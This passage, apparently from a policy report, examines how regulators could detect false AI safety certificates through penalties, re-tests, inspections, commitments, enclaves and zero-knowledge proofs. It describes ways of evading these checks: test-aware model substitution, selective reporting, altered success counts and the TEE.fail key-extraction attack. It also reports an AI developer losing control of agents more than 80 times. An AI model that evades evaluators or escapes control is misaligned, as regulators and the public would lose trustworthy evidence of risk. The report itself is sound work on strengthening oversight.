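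An assessor whose employee reports a developer also needs protection, because the state AI laws don't treat it as retaliation when the developer drops the assessor or withdraws its access. The False Claims Act offers a better model, since its ban on retaliation covers contractors and agents as well as employees. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers.

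Neither California nor Illinois offers a reward for reporting. Their laws make speaking up less risky, but someone who reports a false certificate may still give up a well-paid career in a small industry. A reward could come out of the penalty, as under the False Claims Act. If the maximum penalty is $1 million, though, a 20% share would be at most $200,000, which some frontier AI staff earn in a few months.

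### A lower penalty for owning up

The signer of a false certificate is the person most certain to know about it. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) showed how a regulator can get offenders to come forward without weakening deterrence. The regulator sets the penalty for those who confess slightly below the expected penalty for staying silent, which is the full penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught.

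Suppose the full penalty is $180 million and the chance of detection is 20%. A developer that has lied then faces an average loss of $36 million, so it should confess if it can settle for $30 million. Lying is still unprofitable, because the $30 million settlement is more than the $20 million gain. Confession also saves the regulator the cost of an investigation, and the public learns about the dangerous model sooner.

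The scheme depends on the probability of detection. If that probability fell to 5%, the expected penalty would be only $9 million, and the charge for confessing would have to be even lower. A developer could then lie, collect its $20 million, confess and keep most of the money.

Existing laws use rougher versions of the same idea. Under the False Claims Act, a company that reports its violation within 30 days of learning about it, cooperates fully and comes forward before any action begins may owe double damages instead of triple. In July 2025 the defence contractor Aero Turbine and its private-equity owner settled a cybersecurity case for $1.75 million, and the Department of Justice said it had given them credit for disclosing the problem themselves. American aviation goes further, in that pilots who report an inadvertent violation to a confidential programme within ten days can generally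 avoid a penalty unless they committed a crime.

Honest mistakes, such as the one caused by the faulty grading script, should be treated most leniently, because otherwise an assessor that discovers one after signing may conceal it. A law could impose no penalty on a signer who promptly corrects a mistake and the full penalty on one who learns of a mistake and keeps quiet, as MORSECORP did for almost a year.

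### What heavy liability can spoil

Large penalties could drive assessors out of the market. Small research groups would probably leave first, and the remaining firms would charge more. In accounting, for example, Arthur Andersen lost its clients and collapsed after the Justice Department indicted it in 2002 for obstructing justice in the Enron investigation. The firm had about 85,000 employees worldwide. In 2005, after the collapse, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned its conviction.

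The number of large accounting firms fell from five to four, which made the threat of prosecuting another one less believable. In 2005, prosecutors investigating KPMG over illegal tax shelters agreed to defer charges in return for $456 million and reforms. Many observers thought the prosecutors were unwilling to risk losing another large firm. A regulator with only three competent AI assessors would have the same reason to avoid severe penalties, and the assessors would know tha​t they were hard to replace.

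One option is to use sanctions that a regulator would actually impose, such as barring an individual signer for two years, stopping a firm from taking new clients, or requiring supervision of its next ten reports. Liability insurance can also keep small assessors in business, but it weakens deterrence if the insurer simply pays the claims. Policies should therefore exclude deliberate falsehoods, and a good insurer would inspect an assessor's methods before covering it.

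Fear of liability also makes assessors word their findings cautiously. An assessor might write only that it "did not observe evidence inconsistent with" the developer's claims, which is hard to disprove and gives a hospital almost no information. A regulator can prescribe a form for the basic facts and reject any certificate in which the assessor hedges on them.

Staff at the assessor may also become less candid with each other. If a message saying "this result looks wrong" could be used as evidence in a lawsuit, managers may tell staff to raise doubts only by telephone. A law could protect notes that staff write in good faith during quality checks, and punish destroying test logs more severely than making errors in them. But protecting these notes would make some lies harder to prove, because such messages are often the best evidence of what a signer believed.

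Courts and regulators will sometimes punish an honest firm by mistake. If *q* is the chance that an honest developer pays the penalty, honesty is more profitable only when (*p* − *q*) × *F* > *G*. With a $180 million penalty and a 5% risk of wrongful punishment, the detection probability needed to deter a $20 million lie rises from about 11% to 16%. Raising the penalty would lower that figure, but it would also increase the amount an honest firm expects to lose to wrongful penalties. Better evidence catches more liars and clears more honest firms.

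### No fines yet under the AI laws

As of late November 2026, no authority appears to have penalised anyone for a false safety statement under the new AI laws. Authorities have had little time to do so. SB 53 took effect in January, the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in 2027.

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards against deception and sabotage at that risk level, and said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

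OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the report that accompanied the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes for one. The dispute shows how hard it can be to prove a breach when the developer writes the rule, interprets it and chooses the test.

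Nolan describes a public accusation but doesn't mention a formal complaint. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty has become public since.

By September the Midas Project was alleging that OpenAI had breached SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), relaying a Fortune report, says that OpenAI promised in a framework published in May to give each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such levels in the reports on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it complied with the law and had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no separate assessment for loss of control. A missing risk level is much easier to check than the meaning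 of an ambiguous sentence, so this accusation may be the better test of SB 53.

California has sued OpenAI under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company in early October as part of an inquiry that grew out of the Hugging Face break-in, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring while failing to follow its own internal policies. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business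 practice.

California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), and would also make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. At that rate, penalties would match a $20 million gain only after 8,000 violations. A case could reach that number because courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

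Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, seeking to hold him personally liable. The Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of concealing serious risks in ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is asking for up to $10,000 per violation under its deceptive trade practices law, plus damages. Neither state's lawsuit concerns an assessor's certificate.

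OpenAI told the Associated Press that California had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had investigated openly and published independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

California's complaint also shows how awkward self-reporting can be without an agreed discount on penalties. OpenAI itself disclosed one of the complaint's most striking facts, that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Another developer with a similar count might now reveal as little as it can. But the state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. If so, OpenAI's disclosure was too incomplete to earn much of a discount.

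## Repeat tests and inspections of the auditors

Heavy penalties do little if false certificates stay hidden, and a regulator can't count on an insider to expose them. The regulator can look for them itself by repeating the test and comparing the results. It can also read the assessor's working papers, such as the logs, transcripts, scoring notes and messages behind a report. Or it can inspect how the assessor's firm designs tests, trains staff and deals with clients.

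These checks catch different faults. If an assessor counted 52 successes and wrote down 32, anyone who reads the genuine logs will notice within hours, whereas a repeat test may miss the error by chance. A faulty grading script can leave paperwork that looks in order, so the reviewer has to score some transcripts again. Weak elicitation is harder to catch, because a repeat test that uses the same single prompt will get the same low result. Only an inspection of the firm is likely to reveal that 40% of its revenue comes from one developer.

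### How often would a repeat test catch a false certificate?

Suppose a certificate reports 32 successes in 180 valid attempts, or 17.8%, for a model whose true rate is 26%. An inspector runs 200 fresh attempts and compares the two results with a standard two-sided test at the 5% level. The difference is significant only if the fresh run produces at least 53 successes. The model produces 52 on average, so the inspector finds a significant difference only about 46% of the time.

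Suppose the regulator re-tests one certificate in five, chosen at random, and the assessor has issued five false ones like this. The chance that the regulator picks at least one of them is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. But each re-test has only a 46% chance of finding the problem, so the chance of catching the assessor at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.46)<sup>5</sup>, or 38%.

More attempts improve the odds:

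| Attempts in the re-test | Chance of a significant difference from the certificate | Chance of a rate significantly above the 20% limit | Chance of catching at least one of five false certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 46% | 53% | 38% |
| 400 | 65% | 83% | 50% |
| 800 | 82% | 98% | 59% |

The last column uses the comparison with the certificate. Extra attempts by the inspector improve that comparison slowly because they don't make the certificate, which comes from only 180 attempts, more precise. Comparing the fresh result directly with the limit avoids this problem and shows whether the model is too dangerous to release, though not whether the assessor did anything wrong.

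More attempts per re-test cannot raise the last column above 67%, because the regulator may not pick any of the false certificates. Choosing which certificates to re-test by risk helps more. Suppose there are 100 certificates a year, and 30 look suspicious because the rate is just under the limit or the assessor excluded many runs. If the regulator uses 15 of its 20 re-tests on those 30, each has a 50% chance of selection. With 200 attempts per re-test, the regulator would catch an assessor with five false certificates in the suspicious group about 73% of the time.

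But the other 70 certificates then have only a 7% chance of selection each. An assessor who learns what looks suspicious could report 12% instead of 17.8% and be more likely to avoid selection. A regulator therefore needs to select some certificates at random, which also lets it estimate how common false certificates are.

Under the earlier assumptions, the assessor that earns two-fifths of its profit from one client stays honest only if the chance of detection exceeds 40%. Randomly re-testing one certificate in five, with 200 attempts each, has only about a 9% chance of detecting a single false certificate. Re-testing half of the suspicious certificates with 800 attempts each has about a 41% chance, which is barely enough.

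Honest assessors will sometimes fail the comparison as well. At the 5% level, an honest certificate has about a 2.5% chance of looking like under-reporting by luck, so among 20 honest certificates there is about a 40% chance that at least one does. The regulator should therefore respond to a significant difference by examining the working papers before imposing a fine.

### Fixing the rules before the re-test

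The inspector has to write down the rule for counting successes before the fresh run. If 20 of the run's 52 successes are disputable, an inspector who chose the rule afterwards could pick a total anywhere from 32 to 52 to confirm or contradict a certificate. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol similarly depended on how METR counted cheating.

The plan should also fix the prompts, tools, time limits and number of attempts. Ideally the inspector would run the test twice, first using the assessor's stated method to check whether it was reported accurately, then using stronger elicitation to check whether the method was good enough. If the first run matches the assessor's reported 11% but the second gives 26%, the assessor accurately reported the result of a poor test.

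AI tests can be easier to repeat exactly than pollution tests. The Gujarat back-checkers measured a chimney days or weeks after the auditor, whereas an AI developer can preserve an exact copy of a model and its settings, so an inspector could run the same test on the same system a year later. This works only if the developer has to keep that copy and can't substitute another. Cryptographic records could help prove which version the inspector received.

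### What inspectors find in company audits

The PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, has the longest record of inspecting auditors on this scale. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors review parts of an audit, most often revenue, rather than redoing it. They read the working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. An audit without enough evidence counts as deficient, even if the company's accounts were correct.

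In 2025 the PCAOB examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). It selects audits largely by risk and some at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*), so the deficiency rate is a poor guide to the average audit. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives the overall figure for 2023. Canada's inspector uses its own definition of a significant finding (CPAB, 2026), so its trend is a better comparison with the PCAOB's results than its level.

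| Share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms the PCAOB inspected | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Canadian inspections | 34% | 24% | 23% |

Either American auditors improved a great deal in 2025 or the inspectors became more lenient. EY, whose deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) is sceptical, because the earlier trend would have given a Big Four rate of 14% to 17% and the sample is too large for chance to explain a fall to 8%. The post suggests that the board, or the SEC above it, may have removed findings that staff had proposed, but acknowledges that this is speculation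 about a confidential process.

The Canadian rate barely changed in 2025, which makes a sudden improvement across the profession less likely. But the American rate also fell sharply at smaller firms, so special treatment for the Big Four can't fully explain the drop. The PCAOB's chairman, quoted by Jha, said the board was still working out what had caused the results. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem if it published only a deficiency rate, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the assessors or the inspectors had changed. The inspectorate could have a separate team repeat some inspections, and it could report the results for randomly chosen certificates separately.

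### Do inspections improve audits?

Better evidence comes from comparing auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors that it couldn't. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) makes this comparison, which was possible because some foreign governments blocked inspections of auditors with clients listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection more often issued going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The two groups hadn't differed noticeably before inspections became possible.

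The countries that refused access weren't a random selection, so something else could have changed there at the same time. But the result has some support from within the United States. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that after inspectors criticised auditors' work on clients' internal controls, the auditors issued more adverse opinions on those controls and charged higher fees. They issued more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts turned out to contain errors, which suggests better judgement and not just greater caution.

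Publicity may account for part of the effect. The board must publish its inspection reports, and Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* says the directors who oversee company audits use these reports to compare firms. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay confidential at first, but the board publishes them if the firm doesn't fix the problem within 12 months. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) released parts of two earlier reports for this reason. An AI inspectorate could do the same with a much shorter deadline, since a developer may have replaced the model within a year.

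Inspection doesn't always produce good work. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026), the board found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it selected for 2025, down from more than 75% a year earlier. It has inspected these audits since 2011 under an interim programme that doesn't publish reports on individual firms. The lack of public reports may be one reason for the poor results, and the small size of many of the auditors may be another.

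### When the inspected firm knows the questions

KPMG had poor inspection results in the mid-2010s and hired several people from the PCAOB. Some of them obtained the board's confidential lists of the KPMG audits it planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reviewed and improved the working papers for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme came to light in 2017, after someone inside KPMG reported it. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the lists and over staff cheating on internal training exams.

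With advance notice, an AI assessor could likewise tidy its logs, and a developer could tighten a model's filters. The regulator should therefore require assessors to file their working papers when they sign, only then choose which certificates to inspect, and share that list with very few people. Its inspectors also need cooling-off periods, like those proposed for assessors' staff.

An inspector also needs protection from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision, so the board keeps its legal powers. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that the SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff substantially. The SEC could do this partly because a 2010 Supreme Court ruling allows it to remove board members at will.

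Penalties fell too. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 39 new SEC and PCAOB actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 the year before. The PCAOB brought 84% of its actions before its chair resigned in July. The decline doesn't show that inspectors also became lenient, but an AI inspectorate would be exposed to the same political changes.

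### Europe's private medical certifiers

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and visited the company regularly. It announced its visits, and PIP staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors came. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

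In 2017 the EU's highest court held that notified bodies had not been generally required to make surprise visits, examine devices or check business records, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not meet the rules. A certifier could therefore do what the rules generally required and still miss a fraud that checking the silicone purchases might have exposed.

In 2013, the European Commission told notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years and to test samples of their products. That year, joint teams from the Commission and several countries also began to inspect the notified bodies, which made it harder for one government to be lenient with a local firm. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from over 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 about five years later. Some merged or gave up their designation by choice, so the inspections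 don't account for the whole fall.

Stricter control also caused a shortage of assessors. When a tougher EU medical-device law took effect in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had qualified under it. Manufacturers faced long waits, and the EU later extended the deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028. AI has far fewer qualified assessors, so a regulator that expelled the weakest ones at once might have nobody left to do the work. It could instead restrict a weak assessor to simpler tests or require it to work under supervision.

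The surprise visits carry over well to AI. A developer that knows when the test will happen can give the assessor a more cautious version of the model, much as PIP hid its silicone. An inspector could buy access through an ordinary customer account and compare that model's answers with those in the assessor's transcripts.

### Who could re-test a frontier model?

Governments have some capacity to repeat AI safety tests, but the bodies with experience mostly lack legal powers. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested many frontier models, often before release, but no law requires developers to give it access. If the institute used its access to contradict certificates, a developer could stop cooperating.

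The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also relies mainly on voluntary agreements with developers. It is much smaller, and in 2024 Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, at most $10 million. But it can borrow expertise. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a taskforce that the predecessor set up in November 2024 to pool national-security specialists from several agencies, and a partnership with the Department of Energy to use its national laboratories for testing. That could help with the biological and nuclear questions that few private assessors can handle, although Ho and colleagues doubt that these arrangements will last.

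The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position because the Commission has the power to evaluate models. But the AI Act allows an evaluation only when the information the developer supplied is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. Re-testing one certificate in five at random doesn't easily meet either condition. The office had roughly 125 staff in 2025, and many of them work on other matters, such as research funding and support for European companies.

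Re-testing a sample might need fewer people than it seems. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, with one certificate per model, and the regulator re-tests five of the 24 models. Stein and colleagues think a single threat could require up to a dozen auditors. If each certificate covers four threats and each threat occupies 12 people for four weeks, re-testing would take 960 person-weeks, or about 22 full-time staff. That is well below the hundreds that Stein and colleagues estimate for public bodies that do much of the original testing themselves.

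Those 22 people would be hard to find because they would need to match the assessors' skills in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning, and some would need security clearances. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited specialists from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance so they can start quickly. The regulator would have to keep each specialist away from the work of their own employer and its close competitors.

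### Contracts that forbid testing

Customers and researchers could also repeat some tests, but contracts can stop them. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that was about to buy a licence for a new AI product. Its terms prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The supplier removed this clause after last-minute negotiations, so it may have been only boilerplate, but a buyer with less legal expertise might not have noticed the restriction.

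Government procurement rules require US federal agencies to make sure that their AI contracts let them test and monitor the systems they buy, but no such rule covers private hospitals. Developers' terms of use also commonly forbid requests for working attack code, so a researcher who tried to repeat a published cybersecurity test could lose access halfway through.

Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. A narrower rule could also help by voiding any contract term that stops a customer from checking a certificate's claims. Neither rule would give outsiders a helpful-only model or the original logs. Outsiders could check whether the public version behaves as the certificate says, but they would usually have to leave the most dangerous tests to bodies with special access.

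### Ordering a second assessment

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The order could go to a very large developer or to a licensed assessor (IVO), and a developer that disobeyed would face the bill's daily penalties. IVOs and developers would also have to keep each report and its supporting materials for at least five years, so the Under Secretary could review those materials.

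However, the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the repeat. The Under Secretary could order the original assessor to check its own work, or a developer could choose a sympathetic replacement. The five-year rule also doesn't expressly require anyone to keep the tested model, so a later repeat might test a different system. The power to order repeats covers only the IVO assessments, not the yearly compliance audits. The Under Secretary could fix some of this through regulations, such as by assigning the second IVO and requiring it to write down its counting rule first.

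Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the bill because it licenses competing verifiers and lets the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. But such failures may come too late, and regularly repeating verifiers' tests could expose a faulty verifier earlier.

### Does AI need its own PCAOB?

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could punish poor work by withdrawing an assessor's accreditation. Until it exists, they want developers, insurers and philanthropists to fund independent checks of audits. As with pooled fees for assessors, voluntary payments from developers would be an awkward way to fund a permanent inspectorate.

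Cost is the weakest objection to repeat tests and inspections. The PCAOB had a budget of about $400 million for 2025, but it oversees the auditors of thousands of companies. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, and a compulsory levy on them could pay for a few dozen inspectors and the computing they need.

Confidentiality is harder to protect in AI inspections than in financial ones. PCAOB reports omit the names of the companies whose audits the inspectors examined, which works because a large audit firm has hundreds of clients. With six AI developers, a reader could often guess which one an inspection concerned. Working papers may also contain attack methods and trade secrets, and every extra copy increases the risk of theft. Inspectors could read the most sensitive papers on the assessor's premises and publish only whether the evidence supported the certificate.

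The shortage of experts is the most serious objection, because each inspector the new body hires may be one fewer person testing models. Assessors could inspect each other instead, as American accounting firms did before 2002, but firms that expect to review each other have good reason to be lenient. The accounting firms' system had a poor record. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen's quality controls and gave them a clean report only weeks after Enron collapsed.

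The strongest case is for a small inspectorate that concentrates on working papers, which are easier to check than models. Inspectors can spot an altered count or a missing batch in them almost immediately. The inspectorate could also order a few full repeat tests each year from assessors it chose. Accounting inspectors could teach its staff how to select files, question a partner and document a finding, but they couldn't judge whether three weeks was long enough to find out what a model can do.

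## Technical proof that a test was run as stated

An inspector who reads an assessor's working papers still has to trust that they are the originals. Cryptography and special hardware can remove some of the need for trust by establishing which model the assessor tested, on which tasks, with which code, roughly when, and what the model produced. They cannot show whether the test was well designed or suited to its purpose.

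### Fixing the rule before the result

The tool that needs the fewest resources is a cryptographic commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a fingerprint, often 64 characters long. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that someone who publishes a commitment can no longer change the data, but can later reveal chosen parts and prove that they match the commitment.

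For the model with the 20% release limit, a commitment would work like this:

1. Before the test, the assessor writes a plan that lists the tasks, the scoring code, the limit, the number of attempts and the grounds for excluding a run.
2. It adds a long random number to the file and computes the fingerprint. Without that number, someone who knew the rest of the plan could try every limit from 1% to 99% until the fingerprint matched.
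3. It publishes the fingerprint in a dated public log that it can't edit.
4. After the test, it gives the file to the regulator, who computes the fingerprint again and compares.

Suppose the plan allowed exclusions only when a computer crashed. The model succeeds in 52 of 200 runs, but the assessor throws out 20 successes because the model copied a solution, and certifies 32 out of 180. The regulator can see that the plan didn't allow these exclusions. They may still be right, but the assessor has to defend them as a change it made after seeing the results. If the plan had let the assessor drop any "invalid" run, the exclusions would have complied with it, and checking them against the committed plan would not have revealed a problem.

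The fingerprint also doesn't show that 200 attempts were enough or that the elicitation was adequate. An assessor can commit to a single prompt and no tools as easily as to three weeks of expert attacks. The assessor could also publish two fingerprints, one for a 20% limit and one for 30%, and later reveal whichever plan suits the result. The log should therefore accept only one plan per certificate.

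### Running the test in protected hardware

A commitment fixes the plan but doesn't show what happened during the run. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can help with that. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it or change the program. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the process in detail. In outline:

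1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise a genuine chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, it fingerprints each layer of software before loading it. The chip signs the list of fingerprints, and this signed list is the hardware attestation.
3. The developer and the assessor each supply a fresh random number that the attestation must include, so nobody can pass off an old one as new. They compare the fingerprints with those of software they trust.
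4. Only then do they send in the encrypted model and the encrypted test questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The random number shows that the enclave signed after a certain moment, and an entry in a public log shows that it signed before a later one. Together they give a reasonable date for the run.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for *Attestable Audits* on Amazon's enclaves. Their design has three stages. First, the developer can have an enclave compress the model and sign the fingerprints of both versions, which links the compressed model to the original. Next, the audit enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that ties the result to the exact model, code and questions. Finally, a user sends questions to the model in another enclave and gets each answer with evidence that the audited model produced it.

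The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (harmful conversations). The enclave had no GPU, so they compressed the model to 4-bit numbers.

| | Enclave | Same processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
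| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU, based on the prices Schnabl and colleagues give. They report that it costs 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but the second figure seems to compare the GPU with the ordinary processor, before adding the cost of the enclave. If each of the 200 attempts took 20,000 tokens, the whole test would cost about $232 in the enclave and $5 on the GPU. The time matters more than the money, since the test would take 25 days in the enclave instead of five and a half hours on the GPU.

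Newer chips remove most of this penalty. Trask and colleagues put the overhead of an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 GPU at under 5%, though they take this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and don't report measuring it themselves.

### Google's double-blind test

The work of Trask and colleagues is also the first known enclave test of a company's secret model on another organisation's secret questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, from OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, describes an earlier trial involving staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). That trial used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of biology data.

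In the new pilot, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute separately ran its own set of prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the assessors couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), presents this arrangement mainly as a way to stop models from learning the questions in advance. Hiding the prompts would also make it harder for a developer to tune a model to a safety test.

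The pilot left a good deal to trust:

- Google couldn't rebuild its software from open-source parts in the time available, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, and accepted this.
- Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same fingerprint.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.
- The model ran on one GPU, while the largest models need many.

An enclave's guarantee holds only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against the user. Here the cloud company also owned the model, and Trask and colleagues, half of whom work for Google, acknowledge that this required more trust in the company. They also found that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, not computing costs. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations to inform voluntary standards, which might shorten the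 legal and review work.

Enclaves can also fail. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server can use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys used for its attestations. A developer that runs the test on its own servers has that access, so hosting the enclave with a neutral company would help. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on chips from several makers so that readers can choose which attestation to believe, though a weakness in any one of those chips could leak the model or the questions.

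Sound hardware doesn't stop selective reporting either. Trask and colleagues cite research finding that one developer tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. Each of the 27 tests could have had a genuine attestation. An assessor with two batches of 200 attempts could publish only the batch with 30 successes. In the design of Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave publishes a record when it starts and another with the result, so an abandoned run would leave a start record with no matching result. But a developer could rehearse the test outside the enclave.

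### Proof without trusting the chip

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker. The developer commits to the model's weights, rewrites the model's calculation as a very large set of equations, and proves, without revealing the weights, that it knows numbers that satisfy them all.

Much of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Xia and colleagues explain how a method called sumcheck lets a checker verify such a sum without adding it up again. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the developer answers with a short formula. This halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A developer who claimed a false total would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer in one of the rounds.

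Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presented the first proofs of evaluation results for a range of model types. Each proof for a language model with only 250,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) took about 46 minutes, and each new token needed its own proof. Proving one attempt of 20,000 tokens would have taken 21 months, although many computers could have shared the work.

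Proofs have since become much faster to produce. A 2024 system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (2026) reports proofs for a 32-billion-parameter model that are 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM's per parameter and token. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and *Sable* doesn't yet hide the weights. Another recent system, FlashProve, does hide them. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), its proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read the same text.

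The 200 attempts come to 4 million tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters, all active, proving them would take roughly 140 days on one GPU at zkLLM's rate and two to four days at *Sable*'s. Long attempts would take longer than this, because part of the work grows faster than the length of the text. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs, and concluded that their cost blocks everyday use at frontier scale. But a safety test involves far fewer tokens than a public service, so proving one could become affordable much earlier. No one seems to have published a proof of a complete capability test on a frontier model.

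Song points out another obstacle. These systems generally prove the computation of an integer version of the model, while the real one uses floating-point numbers, and the two can diverge over long texts. The proof might therefore concern a slightly different model from the one on sale. If a test has the model write attack code, a fully private proof would also have to cover running that code as well as writing it. South and colleagues describe this problem for ordinary programming tests.

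Faster methods give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the proving time for a 7-billion-parameter model from zkLLM's 388 seconds to a few milliseconds. But it assumes that different models leave distinguishable internal traces, and its proofs reveal some of the model's weights and internal values.

| Statement in the certificate | Commitment | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
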